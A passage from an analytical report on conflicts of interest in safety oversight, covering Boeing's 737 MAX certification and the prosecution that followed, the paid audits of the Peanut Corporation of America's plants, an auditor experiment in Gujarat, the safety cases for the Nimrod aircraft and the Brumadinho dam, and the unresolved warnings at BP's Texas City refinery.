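Boeing's procedures discouraged engineers from contacting the FAA directly. They had to try to resolve difficult questions within the delegated unit first. They could call the FAA only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The FAA had interviewed these engineers and formally found that they were under undue pressure. In 2013, one of Boeing's authorized representatives agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training.

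Keeping the decisions at the FAA would not have guaranteed a better result. Some of its engineers had little experience with key technical features of the MAX. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much, and 49 percent did not believe it would address safety concerns.

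The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It did not object to extensive delegation as long as the regulator stayed engaged. This seems the fairest reading. The FAA could reasonably delegate thousands of routine findings, but it needed to know enough about the aircraft to recognize which findings were not routine. It had two technical staff for the whole 737 program, so it depended on Boeing to identify the exceptions, and Boeing did not think MCAS was an exception.

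Congress passed a law to reform certification in 2020. The following February, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General still doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify serious new risks at Boeing's delegated unit. The Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them.

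### The criminal case since 2021

In May 2024, four months after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The company had failed to set up and enforce an adequate program to prevent fraud, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The two sides then negotiated a plea deal, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it.

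In May 2025 Boeing and the government signed a new agreement under which the government would drop the charge. Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing at trial, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements. Although Boeing had misled its regulator, the agreement let it choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor, Fortune (2025) reported.

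O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he thought the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of the public (Insurance Journal, 2026). He said he had no authority to block it. Victims' families appealed, arguing in part that prosecutors had misled them about the agreement. The appeals court ruled against them on March 31, 2026, and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026).

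Boeing has been more forthcoming in the civil courts. In August 2026, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband Mick died on the Ethiopian flight, heard the company accept full responsibility for the crash in open court, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026). A Chicago jury awarded the family $29 million. By September, a separate $444.5 million fund was about to start paying the estates of the 346 people killed, an average of about $1.3 million each, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026).

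## Auditors chosen and paid by the audited: Peanut Corporation of America

Boeing paid the engineers who approved much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. US food suppliers likewise often hire outside firms to audit them, then show the results to their customers. One such firm gave the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, a "superior" rating in March 2008. By then, laboratories had found salmonella in several batches of the plant's products.

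### The outbreak

On November 10, 2008, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) noticed 13 salmonella samples from 12 states with the same unusual DNA pattern. By the following April, 714 people in 46 states had fallen ill, about half of them younger than 16, according to CDC's *2008-2009 Salmonella Outbreak Linked to Peanut Butter* (2009). The infection may have contributed to nine deaths. Most people with salmonella never have a laboratory test, and federal health officials thought the reported cases were about 3 percent of the total, which would put the true number above 20,000, according to The New York Times' *Food Problems Elude Private Inspectors* (2009).

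State laboratories found the outbreak strain in containers of King Nut peanut butter, which the Peanut Corporation made in Blakely for customers such as schools and hospitals. Kellogg put peanut paste from the plant in crackers, and other companies used the plant's products in cookies, ice cream and dog biscuits. Companies eventually recalled 3,918 products, according to HealthDay's *Peanut Butter Products Linked to Salmonellosis Outbreak*.

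### One auditor, less than a day

Kellogg required the Peanut Corporation to provide an annual audit of the Blakely plant. The Peanut Corporation hired AIB, originally the American Institute of Baking. AIB's auditor, Eugene Hatfield, first audited the plant in 2007, after contacting its managers to ask for their business. AIB's president, James Munyon, told The New York Times that this raised no ethical issue because auditors earned a salary and not a commission. But audits brought in nearly half of AIB's income, so the firm had a financial reason to keep its clients.

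The plant knew that Hatfield was coming in March 2008. He had less than a day to check a site that processed several million pounds of peanuts a month. People familiar with the audit told The New York Times that he had asked for more time, and that the Peanut Corporation had agreed to pay for it only in future audits. The company also chose AIB's standard audit, for about $1,000, over a version that cost $20,000 to $30,000, according to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent about $8,000 to inspect a plant.

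Hatfield did not have to test for salmonella. His expertise was in fresh produce, and he did not know that peanuts were prone to contamination. He checked that the plant had a system for testing its products, but apparently did not ask to see any salmonella results. After the outbreak he wrote to a food safety expert that he had never thought the bacteria would survive in peanut butter.

The rating reassured the plant's workers as well as its customers. When The New York Times asked workers why they had not pursued their concerns about conditions there, they cited the audits.

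### What federal inspectors found

In January 2009 the FDA sent four investigators and two microbiologists to Blakely, where they inspected the plant on 14 days. Their report, FDA (2009), describes mold on the ceiling and walls of the cooler for finished products, gaps in the roof above a packaging line, and a sink where workers washed both hands and mops. The plant kept raw peanuts, which can carry salmonella, next to roasted ones. The company counted on roasting to kill bacteria but had never established that its roaster was hot enough or its conveyor belt slow enough to do so.

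The inspectors also found records of 12 cases since June 2007 in which the company's own testing had detected salmonella. After one positive result in September 2008, the company kept making peanut paste on the same line without cleaning it.

Comparing this inspection with Hatfield's is somewhat unfair, because the six inspectors knew about an outbreak and had much more time than he did alone. The plant could also have deteriorated in the nine months between the visits. But seven of the 12 cases involved products made before his audit, and he might have discovered them by asking for the test results.

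The company might also have lied to him. Its managers told the FDA that, after each positive result, they had shipped products only once a second test was negative, but the documents did not support this. In many cases the company had shipped before it had any result, according to CIDRAP News' *FDA says firm sold peanut products before test results* (2009). On two days in July 2007, it shipped chopped peanuts on or after the day it learned they had tested positive. The FDA corrected its report after comparing the managers' statements with the records, a check that nuclear regulators had neglected at Davis-Besse.

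The company's original story would have been a poor defense even if it were true. Salmonella spreads unevenly through a batch, so a negative sample does not disprove a positive one. If three in ten samples from a contaminated batch tested positive, a second sample would come back negative 70 percent of the time, even though the batch was just as dangerous.

### Reviewers the company did not pay

AIB's dependence on its client cannot fully explain the "superior" rating, because government inspectors who did not depend on the company also missed the danger. The FDA had not itself inspected the plant since 2001. Its *Establishment Inspection Report* (2007) shows that it paid Georgia's Department of Agriculture to do the work. In August 2007 a state inspector recorded five hours of work and noted uncovered buckets, a damaged lid and a damaged container, but took no samples.

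State inspectors returned on June 10, 2008, and stayed from 9:00 a.m. to 12:30 p.m. According to FDA (2008), they objected to a badly stored scraper, a metal scrubber that might shed flakes, and a dusty fan. They marked the plant as free of insects and rodents, and again took no samples. The day before, the plant had made a batch of chopped peanuts that later tested positive for salmonella.

Payment by the audited company is an even weaker explanation for the result of the second private audit of 2008. The insurer American International Group paid NSF for the audit, which gave the plant 91 out of 100, and then sold the Peanut Corporation insurance against the cost of recalls, according to the company's lawyers. The insurer had good reason to want an accurate report because it would have to pay for a recall. NSF later said that 91 was a low score by its standards, but a reader unfamiliar with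 its scale was unlikely to know that.

Munyon defended AIB by citing the other favorable audit, according to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009). He had a point, because that audit suggests that short visits and weak criteria were common in the industry, and that a different auditor might have given a similar rating.

Nestlé's auditors, by contrast, found rodent droppings and live beetles at the Georgia plant in 2002 and noted that it had no plan for dealing with hazards such as salmonella, Representative Bart Stupak told his subcommittee in *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*. In 2006 they found at least 50 mouse carcasses at Peanut Corporation's plant in Plainview, Texas, according to Medical Xpress (2009). AIB rated the Texas plant "superior" in 2008, and investigators found salmonella there the next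 year.

| Review | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nestlé, Georgia plant, 2002 | Nestlé, the customer | No plan for microbiological hazards; pests |
| Nestlé, Texas plant, 2006 | Nestlé, the customer | Similar problems; Nestlé refused to buy |
| State inspection, Georgia plant, August 2007 | Government | Minor problems |
| AIB, Georgia plant, March 2008 | Peanut Corporation | "Superior" |
| NSF, Georgia plant, April 2008 | The company's insurer | 91 out of 100 |
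| State inspection, Georgia plant, June 2008 | Government | Three minor violations |
| FDA, Georgia plant, January 2009 | Government | 12 cases of salmonella; many sanitary faults |

Nestlé's auditors were independent of the plant and asked how it controlled bacteria. The state inspectors were also independent, but they spent a morning looking at scrapers and fans. Independence seems to have helped only when the reviewers also checked the controls on bacteria.

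Nestlé's approach has limits. Two of its affiliates still had to recall products in 2009, Medical Xpress reported. Having every customer audit every supplier would also be wasteful, and small shops cannot afford to do it. Kellogg's chief executive, David Mackay, told Congress he would prefer an FDA inspection that all companies could rely on, according to CIDRAP News. But Kellogg could have made better use of the available information. Representative Henry Waxman pointed out that an earlier outside audit had found no "critical control points" at the Georgia plant. These are the steps at which a food company prevents or removes a hazard, so the finding implied that the company had no plan for killing salmonella.

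### The false certificates

Kellogg also relied on certificates of analysis, documents in which a supplier reports laboratory results for its products. Prosecutors later showed that the Peanut Corporation had sent customers false certificates, some for products that had tested positive or had not been tested. A federal jury convicted the company's president, Stewart Parnell, and his brother Michael in September 2014. A year later a judge sentenced Stewart to 28 years in prison, according to the website Health Inspector, and Michael to 20.

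The fraud explains why customers trusted individual shipments. It explains the "superior" rating much less well, because false certificates did not hide the untested roaster or the raw peanuts beside roasted ones.

There is also little sign that Hatfield, AIB's auditor, took part in the deception. Stupak quoted an email in which Hatfield called the plant manager a "lucky guy" and wrote that they needed to get the plant "set up for any audit". Hatfield sent it in December 2008, nine months after the plant's "superior" rating, though Stupak presented it as the prelude to that rating. AIB said the email concerned the next annual audit. It does show that the two men were friendly and that Hatfield saw preparing the plant for audits as part of his job.

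Jensen Farms, the melon grower, received its "superior" rating before the 2011 *Listeria* outbreak without any comparable fraud. According to the congressional inquiry, the owners had bought a used piece of equipment partly on the private auditor's advice, and the FDA later named that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak, CIDRAP News reported. Criticizing the equipment would have meant criticizing the auditor's own advice. AIB had a similar conflict because it both audited the Peanut Corporation and sold food safety training to its staff.

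### An experiment with 473 factories

Single cases cannot show how much payment by the audited company distorts audits, because the auditors' time, skill and criteria also affect the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of payment in an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

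Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, for about a day each time, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At such prices, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

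The researchers studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement changed four things:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which could not choose another.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund instead of the factory.
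- The fee was a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.

In the second year they also tied the fee to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

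Toward the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some factories under the old arrangement, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same chimney or drain.

### What the auditors reported

The old system was producing false reports. Auditors reported that particles in chimney smoke were within the legal limit at 93 percent of the factories, but the backchecks found that 59 percent were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a band just under the limit, compared with fewer than one in five of the colleges' readings.

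| Share of smoke readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement | 73% | 19% |
| New arrangement | 39% | 14% |

The backchecks did not cluster under the limit, as they would have if factories had cleaned their smoke just enough to comply. The auditors also reported fewer very clean factories than the colleges found. An auditor who took honest readings and then lowered only the high ones would have had no reason to make clean factories look worse. The pattern suggests that some auditors wrote down a number that would not attract attention.

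Across all pollutants, the backchecks found 56 percent of readings within the limits, whereas the auditors' reports implied about 85 percent. Under the new arrangement, this gap shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5.

Some firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the difference. This is strong evidence against the idea that dishonest auditing is mainly due to auditors' character.

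The researchers also measured pollution at factories in both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, and many of these remained above the limits. These factories had the most to lose from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in under 10 percent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. If the regulator had ignored the reports, honest auditing would probably have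 done little to reduce river pollution.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. A few factories under the old arrangement had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300, but warned that these figures depended on strong assumptions.

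### Which change made the difference

The experiment cannot show whether random assignment, central payment, the higher fee or the backchecks mattered most, because every factory in the new arrangement got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail if made alone. If a central fund pays the auditor but the factory still chooses who it is, an auditor can still win business by being lenient. If the fee rises but nobody checks the readings, the auditor can keep the extra money and invent them as before.

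The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the factories in the new arrangement had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no similar jump at the other factories. The bonus therefore probably made reports more honest, though this evidence is weaker than the main result because something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence for backchecks is weaker still. Auditors under the old arrangement reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise visit, perhaps because they realized it could happen again.

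Comparing the same audit firms under both arrangements also rules out higher income as the reason auditors became honest, because they could have spent the extra money on better work everywhere.

So the experiment supports the reforms as a package, but gives little support to only paying auditors through a third party. It also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. About 30 percent of the factories in each group filed no audit in the first year, and better auditors cannot help with a factory that avoids the audit.

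The package worked on pollution, which suited it because pollution can be measured on an ordinary day and a second visitor can repeat the reading. Backchecks of salmonella tests could have worked in much the same way at Blakely. But a randomly assigned auditor with the same checklist and single day as Hatfield would still not have tested for salmonella, so there would have been no result to backcheck.

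### Which auditors report more violations

Auditors' experience and training matter, as well as who pays them. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) summarized their analysis of nearly 17,000 audits that checked whether nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world followed codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when members of the team had audited the same supplier before, and when the team was less experienced, less trained or all male.

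Hatfield's audit had at least two of these features, since the supplier paid and he had been there the year before. However, these auditors were not assigned at random. Buyers may pay for audits mainly when they already distrust a supplier, in which case there would be more violations to find. A returning team may also find fewer problems because the supplier has fixed some of them. The finding on payment is more believable because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, while the other differences have less evidence to support them.

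### Accountants and test laboratories

Public companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and manufacturers pay the laboratories that test their products. Few people think that client payment makes these audits and tests worthless.

Financial auditors work under restraints that AIB did not. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body that decides who may do the work, investigates auditors and fines them. The law also limits the other services they can sell to a client they audit. Investors who lose money can sue them. A large accounting firm that goes easy on one client could also damage its reputation and lose many others.

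These restraints reduce the bias but do not remove it. Duflo and colleagues thought recent American history showed that reputation alone was not enough, even in markets with only a few large firms. They also cited research on credit ratings, where borrowers usually pay the agency that rates them. The research compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their certification for it, because they were unlikely to be caught.

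Product tests have a different advantage in that other people can often repeat them. If a laboratory passes a toaster that overheats, a competitor or a regulator can buy the same toaster and test it. Repeat testing works less well for food, because two jars from the same factory may not contain the same bacteria. An auditor's impression of a plant on one day in March can't be checked this way at all.

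The Peanut Corporation also paid its testing laboratories, and they still repeatedly told it that its products contained salmonella. But they reported the results only to the company, which could ship the peanuts anyway. Before Congress passed a new food safety law, signed in 2011, experts had suggested requiring companies to report positive results to the FDA. At the hearing in March 2009, executives of three companies that had bought the peanuts agreed with most of the experts' suggestions, with some qualifications. One of them, Heather Isely of the grocery chain Vitamin Cottage, wanted other businesses to receive the warnings too, because small companies could not afford to audit their suppliers.

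## Safety arguments written to reach a set conclusion: Nimrod and Brumadinho

The private auditor who praised the Peanut Corporation used a standard that did not require a salmonella test. A safety case should avoid that problem, because the operator has to identify the hazards itself rather than rely on someone else's list. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, had a safety case. The waste dam at Brumadinho in Brazil had a signed declaration of stability based on a similar technical argument. Both arguments had serious gaps, and some of the people responsible for them knew it.

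### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a school has a gas boiler. The claim in its safety case might be that the boiler will not poison anyone with carbon monoxide. The argument is that a flue carries the carbon monoxide outdoors and that, if something blocks the flue, an alarm shuts the boiler down in time. The evidence is last month's flue inspection and a test of the alarm.

A checklist might cover only whether the boiler has a flue and an alarm. In the written argument, the school explains what each is for, so a critical reader can look for gaps. The reader might notice, for example, that the technician tested the alarm by pressing its button, which proves that the siren works but not that the sensor detects gas. The school can also add a danger specific to its basement that no standard list would include.

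A caretaker who has to show that a boiler is safe will probably collect certificates of passed tests. If asked how the boiler could kill someone, the same caretaker might check the flue for a bird's nest. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes, affects honest people too, and a safety case encourages it by giving the writer a conclusion to support.

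### The Nimrod's open hazards

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The fire probably began when fuel escaped during in-flight refueling and touched a duct carrying very hot air from the engines.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defense technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005 and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

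The Nimrod had been flying for about 30 years when work on its safety case began. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed it was safe for that reason, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. As with blowouts, a clean record is weak evidence that such rare failures won't happen. If a hidden fault destroyed one aircraft in the fleet every 50 years on average, the fleet would still have about a 55 percent chance of going 30 years without such a loss.

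BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning that nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30 percent "unclassified", without a risk rating, according to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, a summary of the review. The two groups overlapped, since the fire hazard from the hot-air duct (H73) was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that the company had deliberately withheld how much remained open.

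The ministry's team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully. Instead it signed off the work and later rated the duct hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ did not read the reports either, but supported the sign-off. The manufacturer, the customer and an independent adviser had all approved the safety case, but only the manufacturer knew what it contained.

In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Aerossurance reported that Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The rupture was direct evidence against the belief that 30 years of flying had already revealed the aircraft's faults.

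In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologized and accepted full responsibility for failings in applying its own procedures.

### A dam with 9 percent to spare

Dam I at Brumadinho held back tailings, the wet waste left after processing iron ore. It began operating in 1976 with a wall 18 meters high, and its owners raised it in stages to 86 meters. They used the upstream method, in which each new wall sits partly on the waste behind the previous one. This method is cheaper and takes less space but carries more risk, according to the indictment by state prosecutors, the Ministério Público de Minas Gerais. The mining company Vale took over the site in 2003.

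Engineers measure how close a dam is to sliding with a factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength resisting a slide ÷ load pushing toward one

At a factor of safety of 1.0, a dam's strength equals the load on it, and the dam is on the point of failing. Engineers require a margin above that because they never know the strength or the load exactly.

Wet tailings get their strength largely from grains pressing against each other. If a change in load squeezes the tailings and the water between the grains can't drain away, the water pressure rises and pushes the grains apart. In extreme cases the tailings liquefy, meaning they suddenly lose most of their strength and flow. To account for this, an "undrained" analysis assumes that the water is trapped.

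For Dam I this analysis gave a factor of 1.09, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019), which means the calculated strength was only 9 percent greater than the load. If the true strength were 10 percent lower than calculated, the factor would be 0.98 and the dam would fail.

An error of that size was quite possible. The calculation depended on unreliable measurements of water pressure inside the dam. All the instruments for detecting movement had been installed incorrectly. Nobody had studied the foundation or the effect of earthquakes, so the engineers did not know what might trigger liquefaction.

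### How the dam passed

On May 13, 2018, an employee of the certification firm TÜV SÜD in Brazil wrote of the liquefaction studies for the Brumadinho dam that "everything points that it won't pass", according to BBC's *Brazil dam*. Two days later, another email said the results left the firm "in a very vulnerable position". In September, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary declared the dam stable.

The BBC reported that investigators found TÜV SÜD's staff had solved the problem by changing how they certified the dam, attaching conditions such as a ban on explosions nearby. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* gives a similar account, in which employees noted that the dam did not reach the necessary factors, then used new, faulty calculation methods to declare it safe.

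Mines routinely use explosives, so "stable if nobody sets off a blast" was a much weaker statement than "stable". A condition can be legitimate, like a posted weight limit on a bridge, but the signed declaration gave only a yes or a no, as BTW Media pointed out, which hid both the small margin and the assumptions behind it. Brazilian authorities generally stepped in only when a certifier reported a problem, according to *Strafverfahren in Brasilien zum Dammbruch von Brumadinho*, a briefing by ECCHR, a German human rights group that supports the victims' families.

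On November 9 a TÜV SÜD employee wrote, "This dam has a liquefaction problem." The dam collapsed on January 25, 2019, at about 12:28 p.m. Roughly three-quarters of the waste poured out in less than five minutes. The state prosecutors count 270 dead, and ECCHR counts 272.

Prosecutors blame commercial pressure. They allege that Vale executives pressed Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, to sign the declaration "or risk losing the contract", according to *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale, German auditing firm* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Fox News (2019) reported that Vale had already dismissed two firms that refused to certify the dam. Prosecutors also say that Vale regularly withdrew work from certifiers whose results it disliked, according to ECCHR.

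If that is true, Vale could have obtained a favorable opinion even from honest firms. Suppose the evidence was ambiguous enough that each firm had a 30 percent chance of judging the dam stable. A client that could try up to three firms would have a 66 percent chance of finding one that approved.

The emails are good evidence that TÜV SÜD's staff knew the results were poor, but weaker evidence of why they signed. The claims about Vale's pressure come largely from prosecutors, and the criminal court has yet to rule on them.

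### TÜV SÜD's defense

TÜV SÜD maintains that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time (Knauth, 2026, *Unfall*). In a 2019 statement, the firm said the declaration described the dam's condition when the document was sent to Vale, and that a very comprehensive report accompanied it. Its chief executive, Axel Stepken, said the same year that nobody knew why the dam had collapsed, or whether heavy equipment or explosions had disturbed it after September (Engineering News, *TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster*).

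The argument about the cause has weakened. BTW Media reports that the technical evidence now mostly points to static liquefaction, which needs no explosion or earthquake. Even if a blast had set off the collapse, the firm already knew that the dam might not withstand one.

The legal argument may be correct, and it resembles Boeing's defense of the 737 MAX. If it is correct, the law was at fault for allowing a dam with a very small margin to pass. That would still not explain why staff who expected the dam to fail its test certified it.

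Vale bears some of the responsibility because it could read about the weaknesses in the report. But Vale's chief financial officer said senior managers had never seen internal documents that described a heightened risk. The arrangement allowed Vale to blame TÜV SÜD by pointing to a certificate, and TÜV SÜD to blame Vale by pointing to the detailed report behind it.

### The courts in 2026

In January 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged both companies and 16 people, 11 of whom worked for Vale and five for TÜV SÜD. The main charge against the 16 is homicide, on the grounds that they knowingly accepted the risk of deaths. A Supreme Court ruling on jurisdiction forced the case to start again in the federal courts in 2023, and hearings began on February 23, 2026, according to ECCHR.

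A regional court dropped the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, in 2024 for lack of evidence that he was involved. The Superior Court of Justice reinstated it on April 7, 2026 (Agência Brasil, *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy*, 2026). In June the same court considered appeals from one Vale engineer and three TÜV SÜD engineers who wanted to end the prosecution (Costa, *Brumadinho*, 2026), and unanimously rejected them (Carneiro, *Tragédia de Brumadinho*, 2026).

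In Germany, about 1,500 people and affected towns are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million. A Munich court resumed hearings on December 2, 2026, with three engineers due to testify. Knauth reported that the claimants' lawyer, Jan Erik Spangenberg, says that Brazilian staff with doubts about the dam gave a presentation to a German engineer, and that the decision to certify it came immediately afterward. His claim bears on whether the German parent company is responsible for what happened in Brazil, which the court must decide. The court was still waiting for technical reports in late November, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (KNA, 2026).

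Munich prosecutors have investigated a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019 but have not charged anyone. In May 2026 they said they expected to finish by early 2027. The time limit for bringing the case to court runs out in January 2029, according to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*.

### Whether safety cases can be repaired

In both cases, people kept a favorable conclusion despite evidence that should have overturned it, but for different reasons. Most of the people working on the Nimrod did not expect to find a fatal fault, so they did not look hard for one and could treat unresolved hazards as minor unfinished work. At Brumadinho, engineers calculated the dam's stability and disliked the result. By the investigators' account, they then changed the method and the conditions until the dam could pass.

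Problems with Dam I's design and drainage had been on record since 1993, but reviewers kept affirming its stability year after year, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History*. An engineer who refused to affirm it in 2018 would have had to contradict earlier reviewers as well as disappoint the client.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and more useful. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that he proposed renaming them "risk cases" and asked that they be, among other things, succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". The new name would remind authors that their job was to find risks. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) notes that the Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

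Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, argued in 2011 that safety analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe, since its designers have already persuaded themselves that it is safe. An analyst given that task for the Nimrod would have had good reason to start with the hazards nobody had classified, and to treat the burst duct on XV227 as evidence that the aircraft was unsafe.

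This remedy would have helped less at Brumadinho, where the engineers had already found the evidence against the dam. A more useful rule there would have set the minimum factor of safety and the method of calculating it in advance, and required the calculated figure to be reported to the regulator. Such a rule is a checklist item and would miss any danger the formula left out. That seems acceptable for a hazard as well understood as a sliding dam, but the rule would work less well for an aircraft with many possible ways to catch fire.

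Leveson also doubted that safety cases had been shown to work. She complained that most of the literature explained how to write them or offered opinions about them, and that very little measured whether they prevented accidents. Safety cases have not been tested in a randomized experiment like the one in Gujarat. Industries usually adopt them after a disaster, when they also change their equipment, managers and regulators, so it is hard to tell which change caused a later fall in accidents.

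Supporters of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod shows only what happens when people write one badly. Risktec, a safety consultancy, concluded that safety cases are worthless unless safety is already part of engineering and operations. That is plausible, but if safety cases work only at companies that already take safety seriously, regulators cannot rely on them to protect the public from companies that don't.

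## Findings that were recorded and left open

According to investigators, engineers at Brumadinho changed their method when the dam would not pass. At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, by contrast, auditors, consultants and the refinery's own managers mostly reported problems as they found them. Between 2001 and early 2005, they described worn equipment, overdue repairs and the risk of a major accident. BP recorded these findings but left many of the most important ones unresolved.

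### The tower that overflowed

On March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a unit that made ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

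The tower overflowed, and relief valves sent the liquid to a drum with a tall stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around office trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

A flare, which burns escaping gas, would have been safer than the stack. In 1992 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited a similar stack as unsafe. OSHA withdrew the citation after Amoco, which owned the refinery until its merger with BP, argued that the design met industry standards. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own standards called for something like a flare when it made major changes. BP engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. By 2005 the stack had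 released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and the companies had investigated only two as safety incidents.

### Four years of warnings

| Date | What reviewers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, process safety audit | 9 percent of recommendations from hazard studies still open, some since 1993; some operating procedures out of date | In 2004 auditors found 20 percent of open actions overdue |
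| August 2002, study ordered by the site's director | More than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years; many inspections overdue | BP planned repairs to docks, tanks and utilities, but never made the proposed study of the process units |
| September 2003, maintenance review | The half of the refinery that included the tower fell below the minimum on 22 of 24 measures | In 2004 managers added a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 percent |
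| September 2003, company audit | Equipment in poor condition; training deficient; managers tolerated overdue actions | Managers started a program to make workers follow the rules |

BP's managers knew why the refinery had deteriorated. An internal inquiry in 2002 blamed a decade of cuts, including a 41 percent fall in maintenance spending between 1992 and 1999. That October, BP's head of refining told managers that the business was in "crisis mode" financially. Staff who reviewed maintenance the next year reported that most action items were "not implemented because of budget constraints."

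BP increased maintenance spending at Texas City by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase paid for breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. In March 2004, for example, a pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire. Staff had found thinning pipe there during a maintenance shutdown, but the refinery had restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. BP's investigators concluded that the company had created an environment where people "justify putting off repairs to the future."

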